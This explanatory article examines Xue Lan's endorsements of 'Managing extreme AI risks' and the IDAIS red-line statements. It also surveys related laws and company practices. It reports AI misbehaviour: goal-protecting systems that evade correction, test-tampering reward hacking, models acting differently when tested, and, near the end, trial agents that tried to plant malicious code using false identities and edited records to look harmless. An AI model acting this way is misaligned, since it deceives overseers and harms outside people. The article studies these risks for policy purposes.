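# Xue Lan, "Managing extreme AI risks" and the International Dialogues on AI Safety statements

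## Who Xue Lan is and which documents carry his name

Xue Lan (薛澜, born in Beijing in 1959) is a Chinese scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University who advises the Chinese government on artificial intelligence. Since October 2023 he has put his name to several international texts warning that advanced AI could cause mass loss of life or escape human control. The best known is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), an article he and 24 other researchers published in *Science*. Most of the others are statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts agree on and sign a joint text.

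A government adviser's signature might reflect official thinking in Beijing or only one scholar's judgement. The first step in telling the difference is to establish which texts Xue signed and what part he had in them.

### Career and posts

Xue took his doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and joined Tsinghua in 1996. From 2000 to 2018 he helped to run its School of Public Policy and Management, eventually as dean. Much of his research concerns how governments cope with emergencies and new technology. He co-wrote books on crisis management and emergency response in China, and he has argued for what he calls agile governance, in which officials revise regulation often, apply it with light tools and work it out with industry. He is not a computer scientist, though "Managing extreme AI risks" devotes a large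 part of its text to unsolved technical problems.

Xue's current posts are hard to confirm. An undated Internet Governance Forum biography, *Mr. Lan Xue*, lists three posts related to AI or Tsinghua University: dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, director of its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), and director of China's National Expert Committee on Next Generation AI Governance. He has also advised the State Council, China's cabinet, though the biography doesn't mention this.

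The two Tsinghua posts also appear in Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), a notice his school posted a week after the *Science* article came out. An I-AIIG event report that Tsinghua had online in August 2026 lists him as dean of I-AIIG and a distinguished professor but doesn't mention Schwarzman College. ("Dean" and "director" both translate the Chinese title 院长.) The I-AIIG post therefore looks current. He was certainly dean of Schwarzman College in 2024, but it is doubtful whether he still is. The only source for his role on the national expert committee is the undated biography.

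### Frontier AI, loss of control and red lines

Three terms recur in nearly everything Xue signed. *Frontier AI* means the few most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, the first version of the *Science* paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) describe these systems as trained on billion-dollar supercomputers and having the most hazardous and least predictable capabilities. They want regulators to concentrate on these systems and avoid burdening small, predictable models with bureaucracy. Which systems count as frontier AI changes as the technology advances, and GPT-4, one of their examples in 2023, no longer qualifies.

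*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues describe two routes to it. In the first, a system ends up with a goal that its developers did not intend, or that a malicious user gave it, and then protects that goal. It might win people's trust, acquire money, or copy itself across servers, as computer worms already do. In the second, people gradually hand over important decisions until they cannot easily take them back, even if the AI system never resists. This can happen because, once AI systems work faster and more cheaply than people, a company or an army that insists on human checks may lose to a rival that drops them.

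A *red line* is a capability or action that no AI system should be allowed to have or take, such as copying itself without human approval. Red lines are a matter of diplomacy as much as engineering, because they only work if rival developers and states observe them too.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue, held in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua, have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Russell is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, also at Tsinghua, is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the American research non-profit FAR.AI organised and ran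 the event with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked on that first meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum was a sponsored project of FAR.AI until it became independent in the second half of 2024. The Forum is a registered American charity, and it describes its purpose in *Our mission* as global coordination that minimises extreme AI risks.

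The dialogues are funded by philanthropy, and IDAIS states on its website that the Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Good Ventures reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Forum totalling $1,167,513, from its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. People from AI companies do take part, however. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice. The organisers and at least one large funder were already worried about extreme risks before the statements were written, so the statements are a poor guide to what scientists in general believe.

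Each meeting lasts a few days and follows roughly the same pattern. In Beijing, the participants spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation and agreeing on a text, which they presented to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. In Venice, they began with sessions on early-warning thresholds, verification and the safety institutes that several governments have set up. They based their statement on those discussions, and politicians and other policy experts arrived afterwards to hear it. In London in April 2026, participants drafted and signed their text within three days at the Royal Society, as Tsinghua University reported in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The organisers publish the statements in English and Chinese but do not publish drafts or minutes.

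Diplomats call this sort of meeting "track II", meaning talks among people who do not officially represent their governments. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), takes that format as its model. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Those conferences later shared the credit for several arms control treaties. Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue, so the comparison comes from a publication with ties to the project, but it does explain the format. Someone like Xue can agree on wording with Americans without committing his government to it, and can then take that wording back to China.

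### The dated record

| Date | Text or meeting | Xue's part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (the 2023 preprint) | Co-author, one of 24 | Bengio and colleagues |
| October 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford | Not among the 19 signatories | CHAI's signatory list |
| 10–11 March 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing | Signed | IDAIS |
| 20 May 2024 | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (the *Science* paper) | Co-author, one of 25 | Tsinghua University |
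| 5–8 September 2024 | IDAIS-Venice | Signed | IDAIS |
| 22–25 July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai | Attended; signature unconfirmed | IDAIS |
| 17–19 April 2026 | IDAIS-London | No confirmed part | Tsinghua University |

Xue did not sign the Oxford statement, probably because he was not at Ditchley Park. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the full list of signatories, which includes only six of the preprint's 24 authors. Geoffrey Hinton is also missing, and both he and Xue signed in Beijing five months later. Xue had already backed one of the Oxford statement's demands by co-authoring the preprint, which CHAI's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) dates to 24 October. The preprint and the Oxford statement, which CHAI released a week later, both call on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budget on safety.

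Xue attended the Shanghai dialogue and may well have signed its statement, but the organisers' own record establishes only that he attended. IDAIS names "Dean Xue Lan of Tsinghua University" among the governance experts who came. Its list of participants, which labels each person with the statements he or she signed, marks him for Beijing and Venice only. The missing label doesn't count against a Shanghai signature, because the labels are plainly incomplete. Hinton and Yao, the two scientists named in the organisers' headline, also lack the Shanghai label, and the former diplomat Fu Ying is the only person who has it.

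There is even less evidence on whether Xue signed the London declaration, and it doesn't settle the question either way. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four convenors as signatories and refers to numerous others without naming them. It doesn't mention Xue, although he is a Tsinghua dean, but its writer was covering Yao's institute and had little reason to list colleagues from elsewhere in the university.

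Xue also sits on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international document on research priorities in AI safety. This role differs from signing because a steering committee helps guide a project before there is a finished text to approve. His membership alone does not show which parts of the document he shaped, if any.

### What a name on a document can prove

Journals such as *Science* require every listed author to approve the manuscript, so Xue at least had every opportunity to read the 2024 paper and accepted public responsibility for it. He had endorsed much of the same argument in the preprint seven months earlier, and he signed the Beijing statement in between. One signature might be a favour to a colleague, since Yao and Zhang, who helped to convene the dialogues, work at the same university and are co-authors of the paper. But politeness is unlikely to explain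 four confirmed endorsements in eleven months, two of which he gave in person at meetings.

Bengio and colleagues call the preprint a "short consensus paper", so Xue's name on it shows at least that he could accept the text. Like any of his co-authors, he might have wanted it stronger, or might have cared about two paragraphs and let the rest pass. The same is true of the dialogue statements. FAR.AI, in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists Xue among the governance experts who worked with the scientists on the Venice proposals, which suggests that he helped draft them. The signatory label alone would not show this, since Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, has the same label and joined only on the second day.

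The paper's preprint lists Xue as its eighth author. The last two are Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann, then at the Mila institute in Montreal, and a footnote marks them for "equal contribution". In computer science, such a footnote usually identifies the people who did most of the work, so Brauner and Mindermann probably drafted the paper, though the footnote does not specify what they did. No known record credits Xue with a particular passage.

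The only trace of Xue in the *Science* paper is a faint one, a citation of two articles on agile governance that he wrote with colleagues for the journal *Chinese Public Administration*. "Managing extreme AI risks" cites them where it argues that national institutions need technical expertise and the power to act quickly, so as to avoid "quickly outdated, inflexible laws". The preprint made the same point without a citation. Somebody added the articles between October 2023 and May 2024. Xue is the obvious candidate, but a co-author looking for Chinese literature on the subject could have found them just as easily. On the most generous reading, he strengthened a point about flexible regulation that he had been making since at least 2019, and the passages on loss of control came from others.

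Xue's own institutions publicized the paper. I-AIIG put the abstract of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* on its English website in May 2024. The School of Public Policy and Management published the abstract in English with a Chinese translation, under a headline that named him. The translation keeps the sentence about the possible extinction of humanity and the demand for a third of research budgets.

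In English, "Managing extreme AI risks" calls on regulators to mandate whistleblower protections, incident reporting and a register of frontier systems. The Chinese translation omits the first two. The English also says that regulators "can and should" require developers to give outside auditors deep access to their models, while the Chinese says only "can". Both changes soften what the paper asks of governments and companies. However, the translation is loose in many other places and the English is printed directly above it, so an attempt to conceal the difference seems unlikely. There is no sign that Xue made the translation himself.

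## What the Science paper argues and what became of its demands

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* argues that the way companies were building AI in 2024 could lead to dangers that nobody had yet observed, and it proposes a spending target and a programme of regulation in response. By late 2026 there were laws and company disclosures to compare with these proposals.

### The argument

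Companies were racing to create generalist systems that could match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and to make them able to pursue goals and act in the world autonomously. "Managing extreme AI risks" estimated that each year investment in training the leading models tripled, chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms became 2.5 times more efficient. The paper does not multiply these figures, but together they imply that effective computing power grew about tenfold each year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). The figure for algorithms comes from research on computer vision, so it is only a rough guide to language models. The paper said that systems better than people in many critical fields might arrive in that decade or the next, but gave no probability.

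"Managing extreme AI risks" also predicted that AI would speed up its own development, and this has held up well. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to AI itself.

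Developers train an AI system by rewarding some behaviour, but the reward usually captures only part of what they want. A system rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests might learn to tamper with the tests. Training data also leaves out situations that the system will meet later, where it may pursue something nobody intended. A capable system with unintended goals might escape correction, or people might hand it power because their competitors were doing the same with their own systems.

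There was little research that could prevent this. The co-authors estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They conclude that governments and companies must act before anyone has proved the danger, because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

The argument depends heavily on that last comparison, but the co-authors don't quantify either side of it. Anyone who thinks such systems are far off has reason to reject it. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, argued that current risks did not need such urgent measures, VentureBeat noted when it covered the preprint. Evidence since then has given the co-authors more support. In early 2026, Bengio told Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the previous twelve months, when some frontier models began to show early signs of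 deception and cheating. Bengio is not a neutral source, though, and early signs of deception do not establish that people would fail to stop a more capable system.

### The research agenda

Some of the unsolved problems in the paper prevent developers from building reliably safe systems. Capable systems can produce false but convincing output, so overseers need better ways to catch it. Systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and in some respects this problem is worse in larger models. Researchers can test large models only by trial and error and do not understand their inner workings. The co-authors also want methods that reduce bias and take account of the values of the many populations AI will affect. They include failures so far seen only in theory or the laboratory, such as a system taking control of the process that issues its rewards.

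Regulators cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities without tests that detect them. The tests of 2024 could sometimes show that a model had a capability but could not reliably show that it lacked one. A model that fails a hacking test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further improvement, so any decision that relies on such a test needs a wide safety margin. Regulators would also want to know whether a system is inclined to use a dangerous capability. Watching its behaviour may not reveal this, since it might behave well only when it recognises a test. "Managing extreme AI risks" also calls for better ways to assess risk across society and for defences against misuse.

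"Managing extreme AI risks" acknowledges that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time. If it can't, the paper says, only "extreme governance measures" would keep competing developers from cutting corners.

### The plan for regulation

Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, so the co-authors want requirements that take effect automatically when systems reach set capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who doubt that AI will advance quickly can accept a strict rule of this kind because it may never apply. The proposal is the co-authors' best answer to the objection that they would regulate based on a guess, but it depends on reliable capability tests, which their own research agenda lists as missing.

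The co-authors also want regulators to monitor supercomputer use and to give outside auditors on-site access to the companies from the start of a model's development. Auditors would have "white-box" access, meaning they could examine the model's internal workings, and could train it further themselves. The co-authors consider evaluations shortly before release inadequate because they would come too late for a system that is already dangerous in the laboratory.

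The burden of proof would fall on developers. A company would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its system will not cross certain red lines and that its risks stay within limits set by government. Companies in aviation, medical devices and defence software already make such cases. The burden would grow with capability, because it is easier to show that a weak system is safe. For a very capable system, the developer would need tests that do not yet exist. Until researchers develop them, a strict regulator might have to reject every safety case for such a system, which would amount to a ban.

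"Managing extreme AI risks" argues that frontier developers should be liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent, including foreseeable harms from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour they cannot predict. For systems that could evade human control, it calls on governments to be ready to license development, keep the systems out of key social roles, halt work on them and require security that withstands state hackers. It recommends that, until such regulation is complete, companies publish if-then commitments, each naming the safety measure they will take if a system shows a particular dangerous capability.

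### How the plan grew

Much of this was missing or weaker in the preprint first posted in October 2023. Bengio and colleagues later revised the preprint, and the *Science* version went further.

| Subject | Preprint as first posted | Revised preprint | *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research problems | One list of five | One list of six, adding inclusive development | Nine, in two groups |
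| Proof of safety | No burden on developers | Companies must show that risks are acceptable | Safety cases |
| Outside access | Regulators, before deployment | Regulators, before deployment | Auditors as well, from the start of development |
| Link to capability | Standards depend on capabilities | Standards depend on capabilities | Requirements tighten and relax automatically |
| Emergency powers | Pause development | Halt development and deployment; restrict autonomy | Halt development and deployment; restrict autonomy |
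| Safety spending | At least one-third | At least one-third | At least one-third |

The estimate of 1–3% appears only in the *Science* version. That version is also more favourable to governments, crediting China, the United States, the European Union and Britain with "positive steps", whereas in the earlier version Bengio and colleagues had found no governance framework for AI comparable to those for medicines or nuclear energy. It omits some blunt passages, including an admission that nobody would know how to make advanced autonomous systems safe if they existed today. Still, Xue endorsed considerably heavier regulation in May 2024 than he had seven months earlier.

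### A third of the research budget

The spending demand barely changed through all these revisions. "Managing extreme AI risks" calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budget to safety and ethical use, an amount it describes as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

A company with a research budget of $9 billion would meet the one-third minimum by spending $3 billion on safety. If the other $6 billion went to capabilities, they would get twice as much as safety, and the two would hardly be comparable. The amounts would match only if the company spent $3 billion on capabilities and $3 billion on something else, such as adapting existing models for customers. Without that third category, equal funding would mean $4.5 billion for safety, or half the budget. The words "at least" allow for that, but a company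 could also stop at $3 billion and say it had complied. The co-authors do not explain how they chose the fraction.

They also leave open where the money should come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Taking computing power from customers early on cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the model's baseline, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. If Gan is right, a company could get most of the safety benefit without cutting capability research. But the results depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

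A company would then have to decide what counts as safety, and it would have an interest in the answer. Work on robustness, which is on the paper's own list, also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities. They would rather label some harmless work as capabilities than let companies relabel capability work as something else. A company using their definition would report a smaller safety share than one that counted every improvement in reliability as safety.

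The estimate of 1–3% is a share of publications, so it can't be used to work out how far companies were from a third. A short theoretical paper counts as much as the report of an experiment costing millions of dollars. Companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research, which would make safety's share look too large. But safety testing before a product release may never produce a paper.

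*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety's share of the output was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Such counts are hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have cut back on safety research or, as the post suggests, its product teams may have started publishing more.

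When the preprint came out, the industry complained about regulation in general. Mukherjee (2023) reported for Reuters that some companies feared high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Stuart Russell, a co-author, called the claim that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said, "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." That is a fair point about how little regulation existed in 2023, but it does not answer the worry about liability. Neither side was discussing whether a third was the right share.

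Zhang Ya-Qin, another co-author, proposed a lower figure. He told the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2024 that AI developers should put 10% of their funds into studying risk, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news service. He had already signed the preprint, which demanded a third, and he signed the *Science* paper two months later. The two figures may be closer than they look, because Yicai reported a share of "funds", not of a research budget. A company that spent 30% of its funds on AI research could meet both targets with the same money. But if Zhang meant the research budget, he was asking for $900 million in the example above instead of $3 billion. Either way, signing the paper is weak evidence that a co-author would defend the exact fraction. Xue spoke at the same forum and, according to Yicai, called for more research on AI security without naming a figure.

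### What companies disclose about safety spending

No leading company appears to publish the share of its research budget or staff that it devotes to safety. There seems to be no equivalent figure for public funders, to whom the demand also applies.

The closest answer comes from Anthropic, which released a snapshot in September 2026 of how it divides its computing power. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what "Managing extreme AI risks" asked for. If spending were divided the same way, safety would receive $540 million of a $9 billion budget.

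Safety research's share of spending could be higher than its 6% share of computing power, however, because it may need more staff and fewer chips than training a new model. The estimate also covers only one week and relies on the company's own classification of its work. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down together. Even with generous allowances, Anthropic appears to be far below a third, though it ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

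Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that Anthropic chose to report computing power partly because outsiders can check it more easily than most other inputs to research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log its workloads, open the logs to auditors and publish the totals. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut capability research from 66% of its computing power to 20%. Such records would make it possible to test the one-third demand, at least for computing power. But developers became less open about their leading models in 2025, after becoming more open the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

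### Which governance demands became law or practice

The regulatory plan has fared better. No known source credits the paper with causing any of the laws and practices below, and many of the ideas were already in circulation. "Managing extreme AI risks" cites proposals from 2023 for regulating frontier AI and testing for dangerous capabilities, which legislators could have drawn on directly.

Reporting duties have advanced furthest. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are the two demands that the Chinese translation of the abstract left out. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027, with incident reports within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according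 to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) reports that the US federal government's Super Intelligence Force ordered work on incident reporting at its first meeting in October 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit still falls short of giving outsiders access to each model from the start of its development.

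The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers. Since August 2026 the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The power to restrict market access is close to the power to halt deployment that the co-authors wanted. The Act may not cover models still in the laboratory, because some lawyers read its research exemption as including tests there. The co-authors had complained in 2024 that existing rules left out systems at the research stage.

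Automatic triggers have made less progress. New York's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but revenue is a poor indicator of what a company's models can do. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a policy closer to the paper's idea. It would encourage companies that have automated AI research beyond a set threshold to move computing power and talent into safety work or into spreading the use of existing AI.

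As the sources describe them, none of these laws requires a developer to prove that a system is safe before building or releasing it. A company that publishes a framework tells the public what it intends to do, but with a safety case it would have to persuade a regulator. Anthropic supported the state laws, but says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer sufficient.

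The closest practice to a safety case is voluntary. Anthropic wrote a risk report in February 2026, and METR examined the section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of the company's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of the report. METR could criticise the report but had no authority to stop Anthropic from acting on it.

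Outside evaluators gained much deeper access in the autumn. As Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and reserved only the right to require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI named METR and three other organisations as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). METR's first major study at Anthropic drew on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

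This resembles the access that the co-authors wanted auditors to have, but with a large difference, because the company chooses whether to invite the evaluators. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators state that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

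Companies have retreated from their if-then commitments. Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that crossed a set threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 in favour of more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to bind the company alone while "competitors are blazing ahead". By July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The co-authors had warned about this kind of competition, and had meant the commitments only as a stopgap until regulation was complete.

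## What the dialogue statements say and how their red lines have held

"Managing extreme AI risks" asks developers to prove that their systems will not cross certain red lines. Two months earlier in Beijing, Xue had signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists such lines. He and the other signatories warned that unsafe AI might bring catastrophe "within our lifetimes", and recalled that scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. The Financial Times opened its article *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* with this comparison. The signatories proposed red lines as a way for rival countries to coordinate again.

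### The five red lines

| Red line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability | "without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | Take actions that increase its power and influence | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Make people better able to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | "substantially" |
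| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out damaging cyberattacks | "autonomously"; "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | "consistently" |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system is able to do, even if it never does it. A system capable of a ruinous cyberattack would cross the line even if nobody used it. The power-seeking line covers actions, so a system could have the means to gain influence without crossing it. The deception line protects the others, because regulators cannot enforce those lines if a system's behaviour in tests misleads the regulators. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and planned to add to it at later dialogues.

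### The route to enforcement

The signatories wanted governments to start immediately by requiring developers to register every model and training run above a set threshold of computing power or capability. Governments would then know which advanced systems existed within their borders and could stop dangerous ones from spreading or operating. National regulators would adopt common requirements to keep systems from crossing the red lines.

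An international audit would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on passing it, which would put pressure on countries that held back. Because the audit would examine national rules and not individual models, a careful company could lose foreign customers if its government's rules failed. The signatories did not name an auditor. The threat of losing market access would be least effective against the United States and China, whose developers have large home markets and build most of the systems the rules would cover.

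Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, using rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also wanted international institutions with enforcement powers, exchanges of researchers, and at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety.

The Beijing signatories listed red lines but did not specify what should happen once a system had crossed one. The earlier Oxford statement (IDAIS, 2023), which Xue did not sign, called for red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but it did not list them.

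### What Venice and Shanghai added

According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers meant the September 2024 Venice meeting to find ways to enforce the Beijing red lines. The resulting IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), takes its title from a phrase in the Oxford statement. Its practical proposals are more detailed than anything in the Beijing statement.

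The most useful addition is the early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case. The Venice signatories defined this as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the company trained the model further or released it. After release, automated checks would shut the model down if it operated outside the conditions it was designed for.

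The signatories also became more cautious about testing. In Beijing they had accepted rigorous tests as one form of proof, but six months later in Venice they wrote that tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee that an advanced one is safe. They added that scientists still needed to reach more agreement on the red lines.

The other Venice proposals deal with relations between states. National safety authorities would meet in a new international body and agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (warning signs, chosen in advance, that trigger a response). Researchers would develop ways for one state to check another's claims without learning its secrets, through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. China and the United States would need checks like these before either could trust the other to respect a red line.

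Futurism complained that the Venice statement was "relatively vague" about the risks and how they might arise. The complaint is fair if you read the statement alone, because the statement relies on the Beijing list for examples.

Xue signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025. His name is on the signatory list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) also names him as a signatory. Concordia is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive attended the meeting.

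Earlier statements treated most of the danger as still to come. In Shanghai, the signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, research on systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" backed by an international body. NetEase, a Chinese web portal and weaker source, reports that frontier models would also need outside assessment and a way to switch them off at any time.

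IDAIS describes the Shanghai red lines as actions that AI must never take, whereas the earlier Beijing list mostly concerns abilities. An action is easier to verify than an ability because it leaves evidence, but by the time there is evidence, the system has already done what the red line was supposed to prevent.

The one-third demand weakened in later statements. At Oxford, IDAIS extended it to government funding for academic and non-profit research. In Venice, the signatories asked only for international research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The summaries of the Shanghai statement by IDAIS and Concordia AI mention no share. The *Science* paper of May 2024 is therefore the last known text that bears Xue's name and includes the one-third figure.

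### The Beijing lines against the events of 2026

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Claude's work does not appear to breach the red line on self-improvement, because people still supervised and helped it. But the line forbids an ability, and the share of supervised work Claude led does not show what it could do unsupervised. The 26% might consist of many small, well-defined jobs, or it might include most of the steps needed to build a successor.

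The wording would be harder to apply if the share kept rising. Suppose Claude led all the research and a manager only approved each new model. Claude would then have human approval but no human assistance. If the signatories meant that a system must always need both, Claude would have crossed the line. If either is enough, Claude would stay within it as long as someone kept approving the models. "Explicit" is also ambiguous, since the manager could approve each experiment separately or a year's research at once.

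The red line on cyberattacks faced a harder test in July, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran 122 trials of AI agents' hacking abilities. It gave the agents internet access and ran them without the developers' cyber safeguards. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten trials. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to win a maintainer's approval. People outside the institute stopped the attacks before they caused harm. The institute had misconfigured some of the prompts, but some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

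No agent crossed the line if an attack must actually cause serious losses to count. But the signatories wrote that no system should be *able* to carry out such an attack, and an attempt that failed because people were alert is poor evidence that the agent lacked the ability. The missing safeguards are also a weak defence, because the Beijing text covers systems that a company has developed as well as those it has released. The main uncertainty is whether the code would have caused serious financial losses if the project had accepted it.

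The signatories of the London statement of April 2026, in which Xue has no confirmed part, had already addressed scale. In the text that Tsinghua University published, they judged that some frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that far more people could now launch attacks that shut down hospitals or electrical grids. Such damage would easily count as serious. The signatories were mainly worried about people using AI to attack, while the British trials show agents choosing targets that nobody had given them. Together, the evidence suggests that AI has crossed the cyberattack line or is very close to it, although neither source demonstrates both autonomy and scale in a single system.

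The July trials also show how much the other lines leave out. One agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless, but the Beijing line on deception would not apply because it covers only misleading designers or regulators, and this agent misled the people running a software project. Some agents publicly offered to collaborate with other agents, which might count as seeking influence. The institute said the worst offender had acted to complete its task. The power-seeking line does not mention motives, so this would not excuse the agent, but somebody would still have to decide whether the influence was undue.

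The red line on weapons may be holding least well. The London signatories cited controlled studies in which AI gave people "substantial" help in writing virology protocols, compared with internet access alone. Writing a protocol is not the same as designing a weapon, and the signatories expected the worst capabilities only in the near future. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies could not rule out in 2025 that their new models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. Under the Beijing rule, a developer that cannot rule out a breach must show that its safeguards would prevent one, but the London signatories described safeguards on current models as "fragile and routinely bypassed".

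The London statement calls for thresholds of cyber capability, backed by a legal agreement, that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. It does not mention red lines. Such thresholds are easier for a company to accept than a ban, and perhaps more realistic for capabilities that already exist.

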